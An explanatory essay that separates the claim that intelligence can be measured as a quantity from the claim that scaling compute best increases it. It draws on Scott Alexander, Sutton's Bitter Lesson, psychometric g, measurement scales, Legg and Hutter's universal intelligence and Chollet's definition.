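# Intelligence as a Measurable Quantity and Scaling Compute as the Way to Increase It: Two Separate Claims

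## The two claims and how they came to be run together

Researchers, investors and critics often describe progress in AI as a growth in intelligence that will continue from year to year. That description usually depends on two claims. The measurement claim is that people can coherently discuss and compare intelligence as a quantity, at least roughly, the way they compare strength. The scaling claim is that the best way to increase intelligence is to add computation (the field calls it "compute") to general methods, with few ideas specific to any one subject. Many arguments about where AI is going, and how dangerous it might be, depend on one or both claims, and people on every side tend to accept or reject the two together.

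An exchange from July 2023 illustrates the habit. A critic on Twitter objected to talk of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems become good enough at designing AI to build better ones, which build better ones still. The critic complained that such arguments need a Platonic view of intelligence. Plato held that beauty or justice exists in its own right, apart from beautiful things and just acts. The critic thought people who worry about AI similarly treat intelligence as a pure substance that a machine could have more and more of, and that their case would be much weaker if they talked only about separate mental abilities.

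The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that the arguments only require intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist".

### The steps of the essay

Alexander begins by describing concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Calling Einstein more intelligent than a toddler is shorthand for saying that Einstein does better at arithmetic, word problems, riddles, reading, learning mechanical principles and building things with them, and countless other tasks. The word is useful only as long as these abilities mostly go together. Physical strength, Alexander's model throughout, works the same way. Some comparisons remain unsettled, such as that between Einstein, who was better at physics, and Beethoven, who was better at composing. Alexander doubts that there is an objective answer to which of them was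 smarter.

He turns next to the factual question of whether abilities do go together. Among humans, people who are good at one kind of intellectual task tend to be good at others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, or *g*. His example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, where verbal and mathematical scores correlate at 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 no relation). He then compares species, where humans outdo chimps at most things, chimps outdo cows, and cows outdo frogs. He attributes this mainly to how many neurons each animal has, following work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others, and perhaps partly to a long childhood to learn in. He mentions software only briefly, noting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, did better than GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both kinds of SAT question.

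This evidence is uneven. The SAT figure is a measurement, but the ranking of species is closer to common knowledge than to data, and three models from one company, each a larger relative of the one before, are a small sample of AI. Still, all of it bears on the measurement claim, and it supports that claim well, at least for humans.

The passage on animals also contains a theory of causes. Alexander writes that, apart from specialised instincts, an animal's skill across a wide range of tasks depends on how big its brain is, how much chance it has to learn, and how efficiently its brain regions connect. A few paragraphs later, Alexander presents the same three causes as a recipe for building AI.

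That recipe appears in the part of the essay about AI. In his outline he promises to show that intelligence has been the most fruitful way to think about AI, and that people who think about it differently make worse AIs. He then gives a history of engineering methods rather than another defence of the concept. Through the 2000s and 2010s, as he remembers it, sophisticated researchers treated "intelligence" as a mystical substance that only the naive believed in. Some of them promoted a rival paradigm built around emotion, embodiment or curiosity. Others said that progress would take patient work by experts, with linguists applying what they knew to language software and neuroscientists designing robot vision. In his account, OpenAI ignored both groups and succeeded with what he calls the "giant blob of intelligence" strategy.

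Alexander takes the name for this from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods using computation win in the end. Alexander adds an old joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, that his speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. All of this is evidence for the scaling claim, because it concerns which way of building AI has worked. Somebody who already agreed that GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2 would still learn something from it.

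In the last step, Alexander returns to the critic and argues that if intelligence is a workable concept, and if enough of it lets its owner get more, then an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. He says at the end that he has shown only that the idea is coherent, and he sends readers elsewhere for reasons to think an intelligence explosion might happen.

The title is a fair summary of the essay, and it also runs the two claims together. Its first half, "We're Not Platonists", is a reply about what the word "intelligence" means, while the second, "We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson", is a report on what works in engineering. The "just" suggests that believing in intelligence involves nothing more than learning the lesson. The essay also uses "blob" for both the ability and the machinery that produces it. The blob is a "blob of intelligence" in one sentence and a blob of compute and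 training data a paragraph later.

The sceptics this blogger describes had also run the two claims together. He compares their complaint to a warning against thinking that a car is made of horsepower, and that anyone who crams enough of it under the bonnet can forget about pistons and spark plugs. The complaint combines the claim that "intelligence" is a mirage with the claim that there is no way around the detailed work. An older post in The New Atlantis openly draws a prediction about engineering from a doubt about measurement. It discusses the technology writer Kevin Kelly's argument that dogs, crows and chimps have different abilities that suit different lives, so there is little meaning in asking which is the most intelligent. If Kelly is right, the post continues, AI research will be "hamstrung by its commitment to *g*" until it drops the idea.

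### Training, parameters and compute

Stating the two claims exactly requires some vocabulary. A system like GPT-4 is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the text and on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have many billions of parameters.

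Training sets those numbers. They start out random, so the network's first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error. It adjusts the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with the next stretch. After enough rounds, the network can continue a sentence, and then a proof or a computer program, although no one has written rules of grammar or algebra into it. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers or on tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, again adjusting the parameters to improve a score.

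Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual designs, a rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A small model with one billion parameters, trained on twenty billion tokens, therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting the finished model work longer on a question or make several attempts at it. "Adding compute" can mean any of these, and people who argue about it don't always say which.

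The methods that can use extra compute in this way are general methods, such as learning from data and search. A chess program that searches through possible moves will look further ahead on a faster machine, and the same technique can plan a delivery route. Domain-specific knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts or rules about one field that people build into a system by hand. For example, a programmer might tell the chess program that an exposed king is a weakness, or a linguist might write out the rules of English verbs for a translation system. Such knowledge can help a great deal, but it takes expert labour to produce, it doesn't carry over to other fields, and a faster computer doesn't produce more of it.

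A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. The score is typically the share of tasks that a system gets right. The score alone doesn't show how the system came to perform that well.

### Weak and strong forms

Each claim has a modest version and an ambitious one, and much confusion arises when people defend the modest version and then rely on the ambitious one.

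The weak form of the measurement claim is that rough comparisons of intelligence make sense. If one system does better than another on nearly all of a wide range of intellectual tasks, it is the more intelligent of the two. If the wins are split, there may be no answer. This gives a partial ranking, in which some pairs have an order and others don't. The strong form is that intelligence has a numerical scale. Every system, whether human, animal or artificial, gets one number, and a higher number means more intelligence. This is a much stronger claim because any two numbers have an order, so Einstein and Beethoven must either tie or rank one above the other. For the scale to support statements like "twice as intelligent", or even "the gap is widening", the distances between the numbers must also mean something.

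Alexander defends the weak form and rejects the strong one, which his example of Einstein and Beethoven rules out. Philosophers still dispute the strong form. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum of opinion within AI research. At one end is "Intelligence Realism", the view that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that researchers can measure in any system. At the other is "Intelligence Pluralism", the view that there are many context-dependent capacities that no universal measure can sum up. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against a single scale. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that this ability "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear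 quantity". AI systems are likely to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and to make odd mistakes even in fields where they excel. This is a serious objection to a numerical scale but a much weaker one to rough comparison, because a system that achieved nearly every goal another could, and many more, would presumably still count as more intelligent.

In its weak form, the scaling claim is that giving the same method more compute increases its ability across many tasks. In its strong form, which is what most people mean when they invoke the Bitter Lesson, the claim is that adding compute to general methods is the *best* way to increase ability. People often leave out what scaling is being compared with. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025), the mathematician John D. Cook remarked that a reader has to go past the opening sentence of Sutton's essay to get the "compared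 to what". Sutton compares scaling with methods that build in human knowledge of the field. It could also be compared with better learning algorithms or better data, and a person could accept Sutton's verdict on hand-built knowledge and still think that a new algorithm would increase ability more than additional chips would.

Some people still hold something like a more extreme view, that compute explains nearly all progress in AI. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post, excerpts a December 2025 essay by the AI researcher Samuel Albanie. He writes that engineers don't adopt the theory by hearing about it; they have to be shocked by what scale can do in a field they know too well to be easily impressed. He had watched publicly sceptical colleagues come round during 2025. The experience is probably common by now, and it is decent evidence that the systems have become much more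 capable. It is weaker evidence for a theory about compute, since the engineer sees a model's work but not the mix of chips, algorithms and data that went into it.

Alexander says that a system will probably do better if it is larger, if its builders arrange it more cleverly and if they train it on more data, which is a broader claim than that compute alone is enough. By the arithmetic above, a larger network and more text both use more compute, so a believer in scaling can claim those two, although chips don't supply the text. But people have to come up with the arrangement, which includes how the parts of the network connect and the procedure by which it learns. He calls the brain's arrangement only "mildly clever", yet when he imagines a machine smarter than humans, he has its builders arrange it "very cleverly". He does reject hand-coding knowledge of particular fields. His history of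 AI supports him there, but we can't tell from it how much of OpenAI's success came from size and how much from good general ideas about what to build at that size.

The measurement claim is about whether "more intelligent" means anything definite, and the scaling claim is about how to get more intelligence. Different evidence would refute them, since the measurement claim fails if abilities do not rise and fall together, while the strong scaling claim fails if some other use of the same money and effort raises ability more.

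## In what sense intelligence is a quantity

People compare strength every day without supposing that it is a substance. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander explains what it means for Mike Tyson to be stronger than his grandmother. Tyson could lift heavier weights, beat her at boxing and wrestling, and squeeze harder. Each of these comparisons can be divided further, since there are many ways to test a grip and many days to do it on. The list is endless, but "stronger" can summarize it because Tyson would win practically every comparison. Comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger is harder. If Tyson would win at boxing and Schwarzenegger at weightlifting, there may be no further fact about which of them is stronger.

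The strictest version of such a partial ranking, which mathematicians call a partial order, puts one person above another only if he does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Two people can be unordered in this ranking without being tied. If Tyson and Schwarzenegger were tied, a month of extra training would put Schwarzenegger ahead. But he would still lose the boxing match, so neither man would rank above the other.

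Taken literally, this rule is too strict. Given endless tests, the grandmother will win at least one, and humans don't beat chimps at everything either, so the weak form of the measurement claim requires wins only on nearly all tasks. But under a looser rule, counting wins can rank systems in a circle. A can beat B on two tasks out of three, B can beat C on two out of three, and C can still beat A on two out of three. A high threshold mostly prevents this, because if "more intelligent" requires a win on at least 95% of tasks, a circle needs at least twenty systems.

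Strength and intelligence could each turn out to be useless concepts. Alexander says that people should give up the word "strength" if arm strength didn't correlate with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights. The same would hold for "intelligence" if arithmetic ability didn't correlate with reading ability.

Alexander compares the correlation of 0.72 between SAT maths and verbal scores with a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. A correlation of 0.72 means that if a student is one standard deviation above average in maths (better than about 84% of the others), the best guess is that she is 0.72 standard deviations above average on the verbal section. Many students will score well above or below that guess.

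The more recent *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* gives a higher correlation between reading and writing and maths, 0.84, for 37,688 Connecticut students who sat the test in spring 2019. Correcting for measurement error, the luck that moves a student's score from one day to the next, raises this to 0.90. These students took a redesigned test, and they sat it during the school day, which probably brought in many who would not have signed up by themselves. Including such students tends to raise correlations. Even so, 0.72 doesn't look exaggerated. But both sections are timed written tests of things that schools teach, so a high correlation between them is only modest evidence about intellectual ability at large.

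Grip strength in the two hands correlates at only 0.76, even though squeezing with the left hand and squeezing with the right are nearly the same task. In *Overlap of Subcutaneous Adiposity Across World Health Organization Body Mass Index-for-Age Categories*, 74 of 196 children aged 6 to 12 gripped harder with their non-dominant hand. Alexander's comparison therefore favors strength, if anything, because he compares two rather different mental tests with two almost identical physical ones, and the two correlations are still about equal.

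Alexander also mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, once scored 135 on an IQ test. It is surprising both that a man selected purely for chess scored in the 99th percentile and that the best chess player on earth scored lower than some professors at the local university would. We should expect both results if abilities are moderately correlated, because people who are extreme in one ability then tend to be above average, but less extreme, in the others.

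### How psychologists extract a general factor

Ten tests have forty-five pairwise correlations, and psychologists wanted a way to summarise them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on quite different mental tests all correlated positively with one another, a pattern now known as the positive manifold. He proposed that a single hidden variable, *g*, accounted for it.

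The usual calculation is easiest to follow with three tests, where every pair correlates at 0.5. The analyst begins by rescaling the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation, and measures how much people differ). The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Next the analyst looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that differs as much as possible from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise anybody could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. No test here is special, so the best weights are equal, at about 0.577 each. The variance of the sum is then

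(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 2

This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance, 2, is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. It accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67%. Sums that contrast the tests with one another account for the remaining unit. For example, the score on test A minus the score on test B, with weights of about 0.707 and −0.707, has a variance of 0.5, as does the contrast between test C and the other two. The eigenvalues are therefore 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

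How impressive is 67%? Three completely unrelated tests would already give 33%, because any one of them holds a third of the variance. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share of the first component is

r + (1 − r)/k

and with a large number of tests it sinks towards *r* itself. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for human test batteries. In a battery of ten equally correlated tests, a share of 50% would need correlations of about 0.44. So when somebody says that *g* accounts for half the variance in mental ability, they are saying that mental tests correlate moderately well with one another. The existence of a general factor adds nothing to this, because any table of positive correlations yields a first component with positive weights on every test.

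The component does add a ranking of people whom the partial order leaves unranked. Suppose Anna scores one standard deviation above average on all three tests, while Ben scores two above on the first, one above on the second and exactly average on the third. Each beats the other on one test, yet they tie exactly on the first component, at 1.73. If Ben did slightly better on his best test, the component would rank him as more intelligent than Anna, even though there may be no answer to which of them is.

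For humans, the resulting number is still informative. Krakauer notes that *g* predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and that researchers have reported something like it in mice. He also describes John Carroll's large survey of factor studies, which arranged abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top and narrow skills at the bottom. Between them were broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has already learned). Critics since Louis Thurstone in the 1930s have objected that a single number loses the information in the lower levels, which is true of any average.

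### The same correlations from different causes

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first component of scores on a set of tests, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all of them. Psychometric *g* can exist without psychological *g*. Spearman thought of psychological *g* as "mental energy". The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested processing speed or the efficiency of neurons, and others have pointed to a network linking the frontal and parietal parts of the brain. These are guesses, and several theories don't include a single underlying capacity.

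If a single cause, *g*, accounts for half the variance in each of the three tests from the last example, and the other half comes from something peculiar to each test, then every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation, the sampling theory. He proposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, which vary from person to person, and that each test draws on some of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 500, any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The scores correlate because the tests overlap, even though nobody in this example has a general ability.

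Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. In this model, abilities start out separate but strengthen one another as they develop. A good memory makes it easier to build a vocabulary, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. In a simplified version with three abilities, each has its own natural limit, the limits are uncorrelated, and each ability ends up at its limit plus a fifth of the levels of the other two. Solving the three equations shows that each ability's final level is proportional to four times its own limit plus the other two limits. On that scale, each ability has a variance of 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, and any two abilities have a covariance of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The correlation is therefore 9/18, or 0.5 again.

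Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea, except that tests draw on some processes far more often than others. Nearly every test requires people to hold information in mind and control their attention, but only a few require them to rotate shapes. The theory also treats the processes as bottlenecks, so a large vocabulary can't make up for losing track of the question. People with weak attention therefore do worse on tests of every kind, which makes the scores correlate, even though attention is only one process among many and is not itself "intelligence".

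We can't tell from a table of test scores which of these explanations is right, because all of them can account for the same table. Other evidence might distinguish them. For instance, mutualism implies that abilities should become more closely linked as children develop, while a fixed common cause gives us no particular reason to expect that.

The measurement claim holds whichever theory is right. Strength, for example, has several causes. Alexander says strong arms go with strong legs because of age, health, testosterone and the fact that athletes train their whole bodies. He gives a similar mix of reasons why mental skills go together, including schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and skill at taking tests. "Stronger" and "smarter" remain useful words because results on different tests correlate. The cause matters much more to anyone who wants to *increase* intelligence, since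 a single cause would give them one thing to work on, and a thousand overlapping elements would not.

### Smarter, a step smarter, twice as smart

"Smarter" makes sense as long as intelligence can be ranked. Many claims about intelligence require more than a ranking, and whether they make sense depends on what kind of scale intelligence can be measured on.

An ordinal scale gives only the order. If three people score 1, 2 and 3, we could relabel the scores 1, 4 and 9 without losing any information. On an interval scale the distances are meaningful too, though the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as kilograms or kelvins, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only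 on this kind of scale.

An *ordinal* scale is enough to say that Ada is smarter than Bob. Saying that Ada is as far above Bob as Bob is above Carl requires an *interval* scale, and saying that Ada is twice as smart as Bob requires a *ratio* scale. Strength can sometimes be measured on a ratio scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, gives the example of the deadlift, where going from 50 to 60 to 70 kilograms is two equal increases in strength, minor objections aside. The essay contrasts this with football. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than an average child in the playground, but there is no natural unit for comparing those two gaps. We can measure a footballer's sprint speed on a ratio scale, in metres per second, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

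According to the essay, a measurement depends on two inferences, one from the score to the thing the test measures, and another from that thing to what people care about. These inferences usually preserve order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But they preserve the size of the difference only if both are almost exact, and it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better. Even mental measures with true zeros have this problem. Halving one's reaction time makes one twice as fast but not twice as smart, and a memory athlete who can repeat hundreds of digits, when most people manage about seven, is not a superintelligence.

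IQ looks like an interval scale because of how its designers construct the scores. In the classical procedure, they rank people by their total scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Going from 85 to 100 takes somebody past about a third of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2%. Both steps are 15 points, but the data don't show that they are equal increases in intelligence. An IQ of 150 also doesn't mean one and a half times as much intelligence as an IQ of 100, because the designers could just as well have set the average at 0.

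The SAT involves similar choices, which the College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) documents. The designers wanted each section to run from 200 to 800, with an average of 500 for college-bound students, a standard deviation of about 100, and a margin of error that stayed roughly constant along the scale. They tried two formulas for turning right answers into points, and used one for the maths section and the other for the reading test. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the distance between 500 and 600 depends partly on which formula the designers chose.

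The Elo system rates chess players on a real scale, but its units are odds of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, whether they are beginners or grandmasters, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The best chess programs now never lose to a human, so their odds against us are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. A large part of their advantage is that they don't blunder. It is even less clear why odds of success should serve as units of ability in mathematics or medicine, where there is usually no opponent to beat.

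The y-axis essay points out that people can often rank the gaps between things as well as the things themselves, which gives more information than a ranking but less than an interval scale. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger. With intelligence, the order alone implies that the gap between a toddler and Einstein is bigger than the gap between a physics student and Einstein, because the student ranks between them. Such comparisons don't establish that intelligence is growing exponentially, a claim that has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the units.

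None of this proves that such units are impossible. Early thermometers had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand differently and gave scales that disagreed. Physicists solved it with thermodynamics, after long work going back and forth between theory and instruments. Someone might one day develop a comparable theory for intelligence, though the essay is not optimistic about this. Nobody yet has a theory for determining whether going from an IQ of 130 to 145 is a big step or a small one.

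### Can machines share a scale?

So far this section has considered only people, who are built very much alike. After Alexander's essay appeared, one reader illustrated why this matters with a "football quotient", a single number that combines dribbling, shooting and the other skills of the game. It would work tolerably well for humans, though it would be unfair to goalkeepers. If the quotient had a written part on the rules and a physical part on the pitch, American adults' scores on the two would probably correlate, since people who play tend to learn the rules. GPT-4 would do brilliantly on the written part but couldn't take the physical part at all, while a trained monkey could do the physical part but not the written one. The reader's explanation was that nearly all humans have eyes, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, whereas an AI system may lack any of these. It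 therefore makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

Another reader replied that this would have been a good objection five years earlier, but that by 2023 AI was advancing mostly by making one kind of model larger and training it on more data, rather than by adding new components. He also thought the objection was mistaken about which similarity matters in humans. Neurons have much the same design throughout one person's brain, but that design varies between people, so someone with better neurons should do better at everything. He expected raw computation to play a similar role in AI.

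This reply is a convincing defence of comparisons among language models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly explains why single scores work: human brains resemble one another, as do language models, so each group has its own common axis. Single scores would work less well if humans took the models' tests or models took ours. The essay suggests that a bat scientist would be astonished by human vision and appalled by human sonar. But the original reply also defends the measurement claim with a premise about engineering. Today's models are easy to rank partly because their builders converged on one design. If builders moved to a range of specialised designs next year, the ranking could break down without any change in the meaning of "intelligence".

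Even if every system could take every test, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would object to measuring intelligence with a single score. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they imagine sorting all cognitive tasks into types, giving each type a weight and combining the results. A system might score 3.56 on Model X, but there will always be a Model Y, about equally reasonable, that gives a very different number. Using humans as the standard only hides the problem, because we count what we are good at. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or hold more than a few things in mind at once, but we don't count these limits against human intelligence. It is also hard to decide whether to include vision. It takes very sophisticated processing, so leaving it out of general intelligence seems wrong, but including it means treating it as the same kind of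 thing as solving verbal puzzles.

The more strongly the tests correlate, the less the arbitrary weights matter. Suppose two teams each assemble ten tests with none in common, and all twenty tests correlate at 0.5. The teams' total scores will correlate at 0.91. If none of the tests correlated, the totals wouldn't either, and a person's result would depend entirely on which battery was used. For humans, the choice of battery matters little, since Krakauer reports that *g* factors from independently built batteries correlate above 0.95. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept the principle, since they say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They then follow the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences in describing human skills as poorly correlated. That is hard to reconcile with a century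 of test results, although psychologists chose those tests and mostly left out skills like grasping and reading faces. How strongly abilities correlate in AI systems is an empirical question.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also blame linear thinking for the habit of dismissing an AI system because of a single ridiculous mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that on a linear scale, an error no human would make puts the system far below us. The warning is useful, but it only counts against a crude version of the scale. Somebody who believes in *g* expects people to have uneven abilities, as Kasparov did, and wouldn't discard a summary of a thousand results because of one of them. Similarly, we don't conclude that humans are stupid just because optical illusions fool everybody.

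Pluralists go further and question whether different systems are solving the same problems. Oldenburg and colleagues discuss the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far it has gone and in which direction. This method works well in featureless sand but would fail in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Realists reply that ants and humans use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that humans impose the description "planning a route" from outside, and that the ant does no such planning.

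The worry is reasonable for ants, but much less so for tasks that people set. If somebody asks two programs to repair the same piece of software, that person has defined the problem and what counts as solving it, however differently the programs work inside. Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

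According to the paper, realists also hold that one computational process underlies all intelligence, and that systems rank by how closely they approximate it. The weak measurement claim doesn't require such a process. An octopus does much of its thinking in its arms, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single algorithm behind all intelligence, but we can still test whether it can open more kinds of jar than another animal.

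Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, and that talk of "the AI" wrongly suggests a being with a will of its own. His argument doesn't rule out treating intelligence as a quantity, because a capacity can come in amounts, just as we compare strength even though it isn't an entity.

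His more troublesome point for measurement is that the word "intelligence" covers two properties. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. In healthy people the two always occur together, though a person with severe amnesia can keep great expertise and learn nothing new. In AI development they are typically separate, because a company trains a model, tests it and then deploys it. A deployed model might therefore write better software than almost any human and still learn nothing from the experience. A child who can't code learns something every day. Anyone who wants to rank the two by intelligence first has to say whether they mean skill or the ability to acquire it.

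## How the definition chosen changes what counts as more intelligence

Some definitions of intelligence measure what a system can do, while others measure how quickly it learns. Three influential definitions treat intelligence as a matter of degree, but the same extra compute could make a system more intelligent under one and less intelligent under another.

### Reward in every computable environment

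Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the most precise of the three. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and took as the common core an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula makes this exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal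 intelligence.

If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, the simpler one has a weight of 1/1,024 and the other about one in a million, so a perfect performance in the complex environment counts for no more than an improvement of a thousandth in the simple one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one.

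Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, as a reason for these weights.

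The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would count as a simple environment and Deep Blue would score as much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can alter the relative intelligence of agents, though they expect it to matter little for highly capable ones. So even this formula doesn't fully solve the problem of Model X and Model Y.

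Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include compute. They consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong", since nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But more compute can raise an agent's score by improving its choices. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only its next reward will usually stay at the bottom, while one that does the extra calculation needed to look two steps ahead will climb.

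Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment consistent with its observations, weights each one by its simplicity, works through all the possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because nobody can compute K. One could search for the shortest description of an environment by trying programs from the shortest upwards, but some programs run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that will eventually stop. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this makes it hard to build even a practical test from the definition.

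*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a bounded version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and allows each *t* steps of computation per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. At the start, it searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate their rewards, and it discards the rest.

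There are roughly 2^*l* programs to run, so each action takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps, in addition to the even larger amount of computation needed for the proofs. If *l* is 100, which is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and *t* is 1,000, a single action takes about 10³³ steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 million years. Doubling the compute increases the program length it can handle by one bit, and multiplying the compute by a thousand increases it by about ten bits.

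This makes brute computation a hopeless way to reach universal intelligence, even though the quantity has an exact definition. The result doesn't refute the scaling claim, because the general methods people scale don't try every possible program. Training a neural network, for example, changes the parameters in directions that reduce the error. But somebody had to come up with that idea about where to search.

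### Skill that developers can buy

A developer with enough data can train a program to play a game superbly even if the program learns very slowly. François Chollet, an AI researcher, constructed a definition that gives little credit for this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula is roughly

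intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system contains before training, as a share of the information in a full solution. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and didn't already have, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution must go beyond what the system started with and what worked in training. The full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, and weights each task by how much people value it.

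Imagine two programs that learn the same card game. Both reach a skill of 0.8, and for both the difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.1. The quick learner gets there with 0.4 units of experience, while the slow learner needs 1.9, because it has to encounter much of the same information several times before absorbing it. Their scores are

quick learner: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8

slow learner: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.2

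The two play equally well, but on this task the quick learner is four times as intelligent.

The developers of the slow learner now get more compute. If they use it to play the same games faster, the score stays at 0.2. If they use it to play many more games, so that skill rises to 0.9 and experience to 3.5, the score falls to 0.125, and the program is less intelligent by this measure even though it plays better. If they instead use it to analyse each game more thoroughly, and the program reaches its old skill with only 0.7 units of experience, the score rises to 0.5. Training a language model on more text resembles playing more games, although a larger network may also learn more from each token.

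Chollet deliberately left computation out of the formula. He suggests that researchers could add terms for the efficient use of compute, time or energy, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. But he rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale, arguing that human intelligence is general only in the limited way that physical fitness is. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but at finding the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest possible algorithms. He therefore ties every comparison to a range of tasks, and recommends the range that humans can learn.

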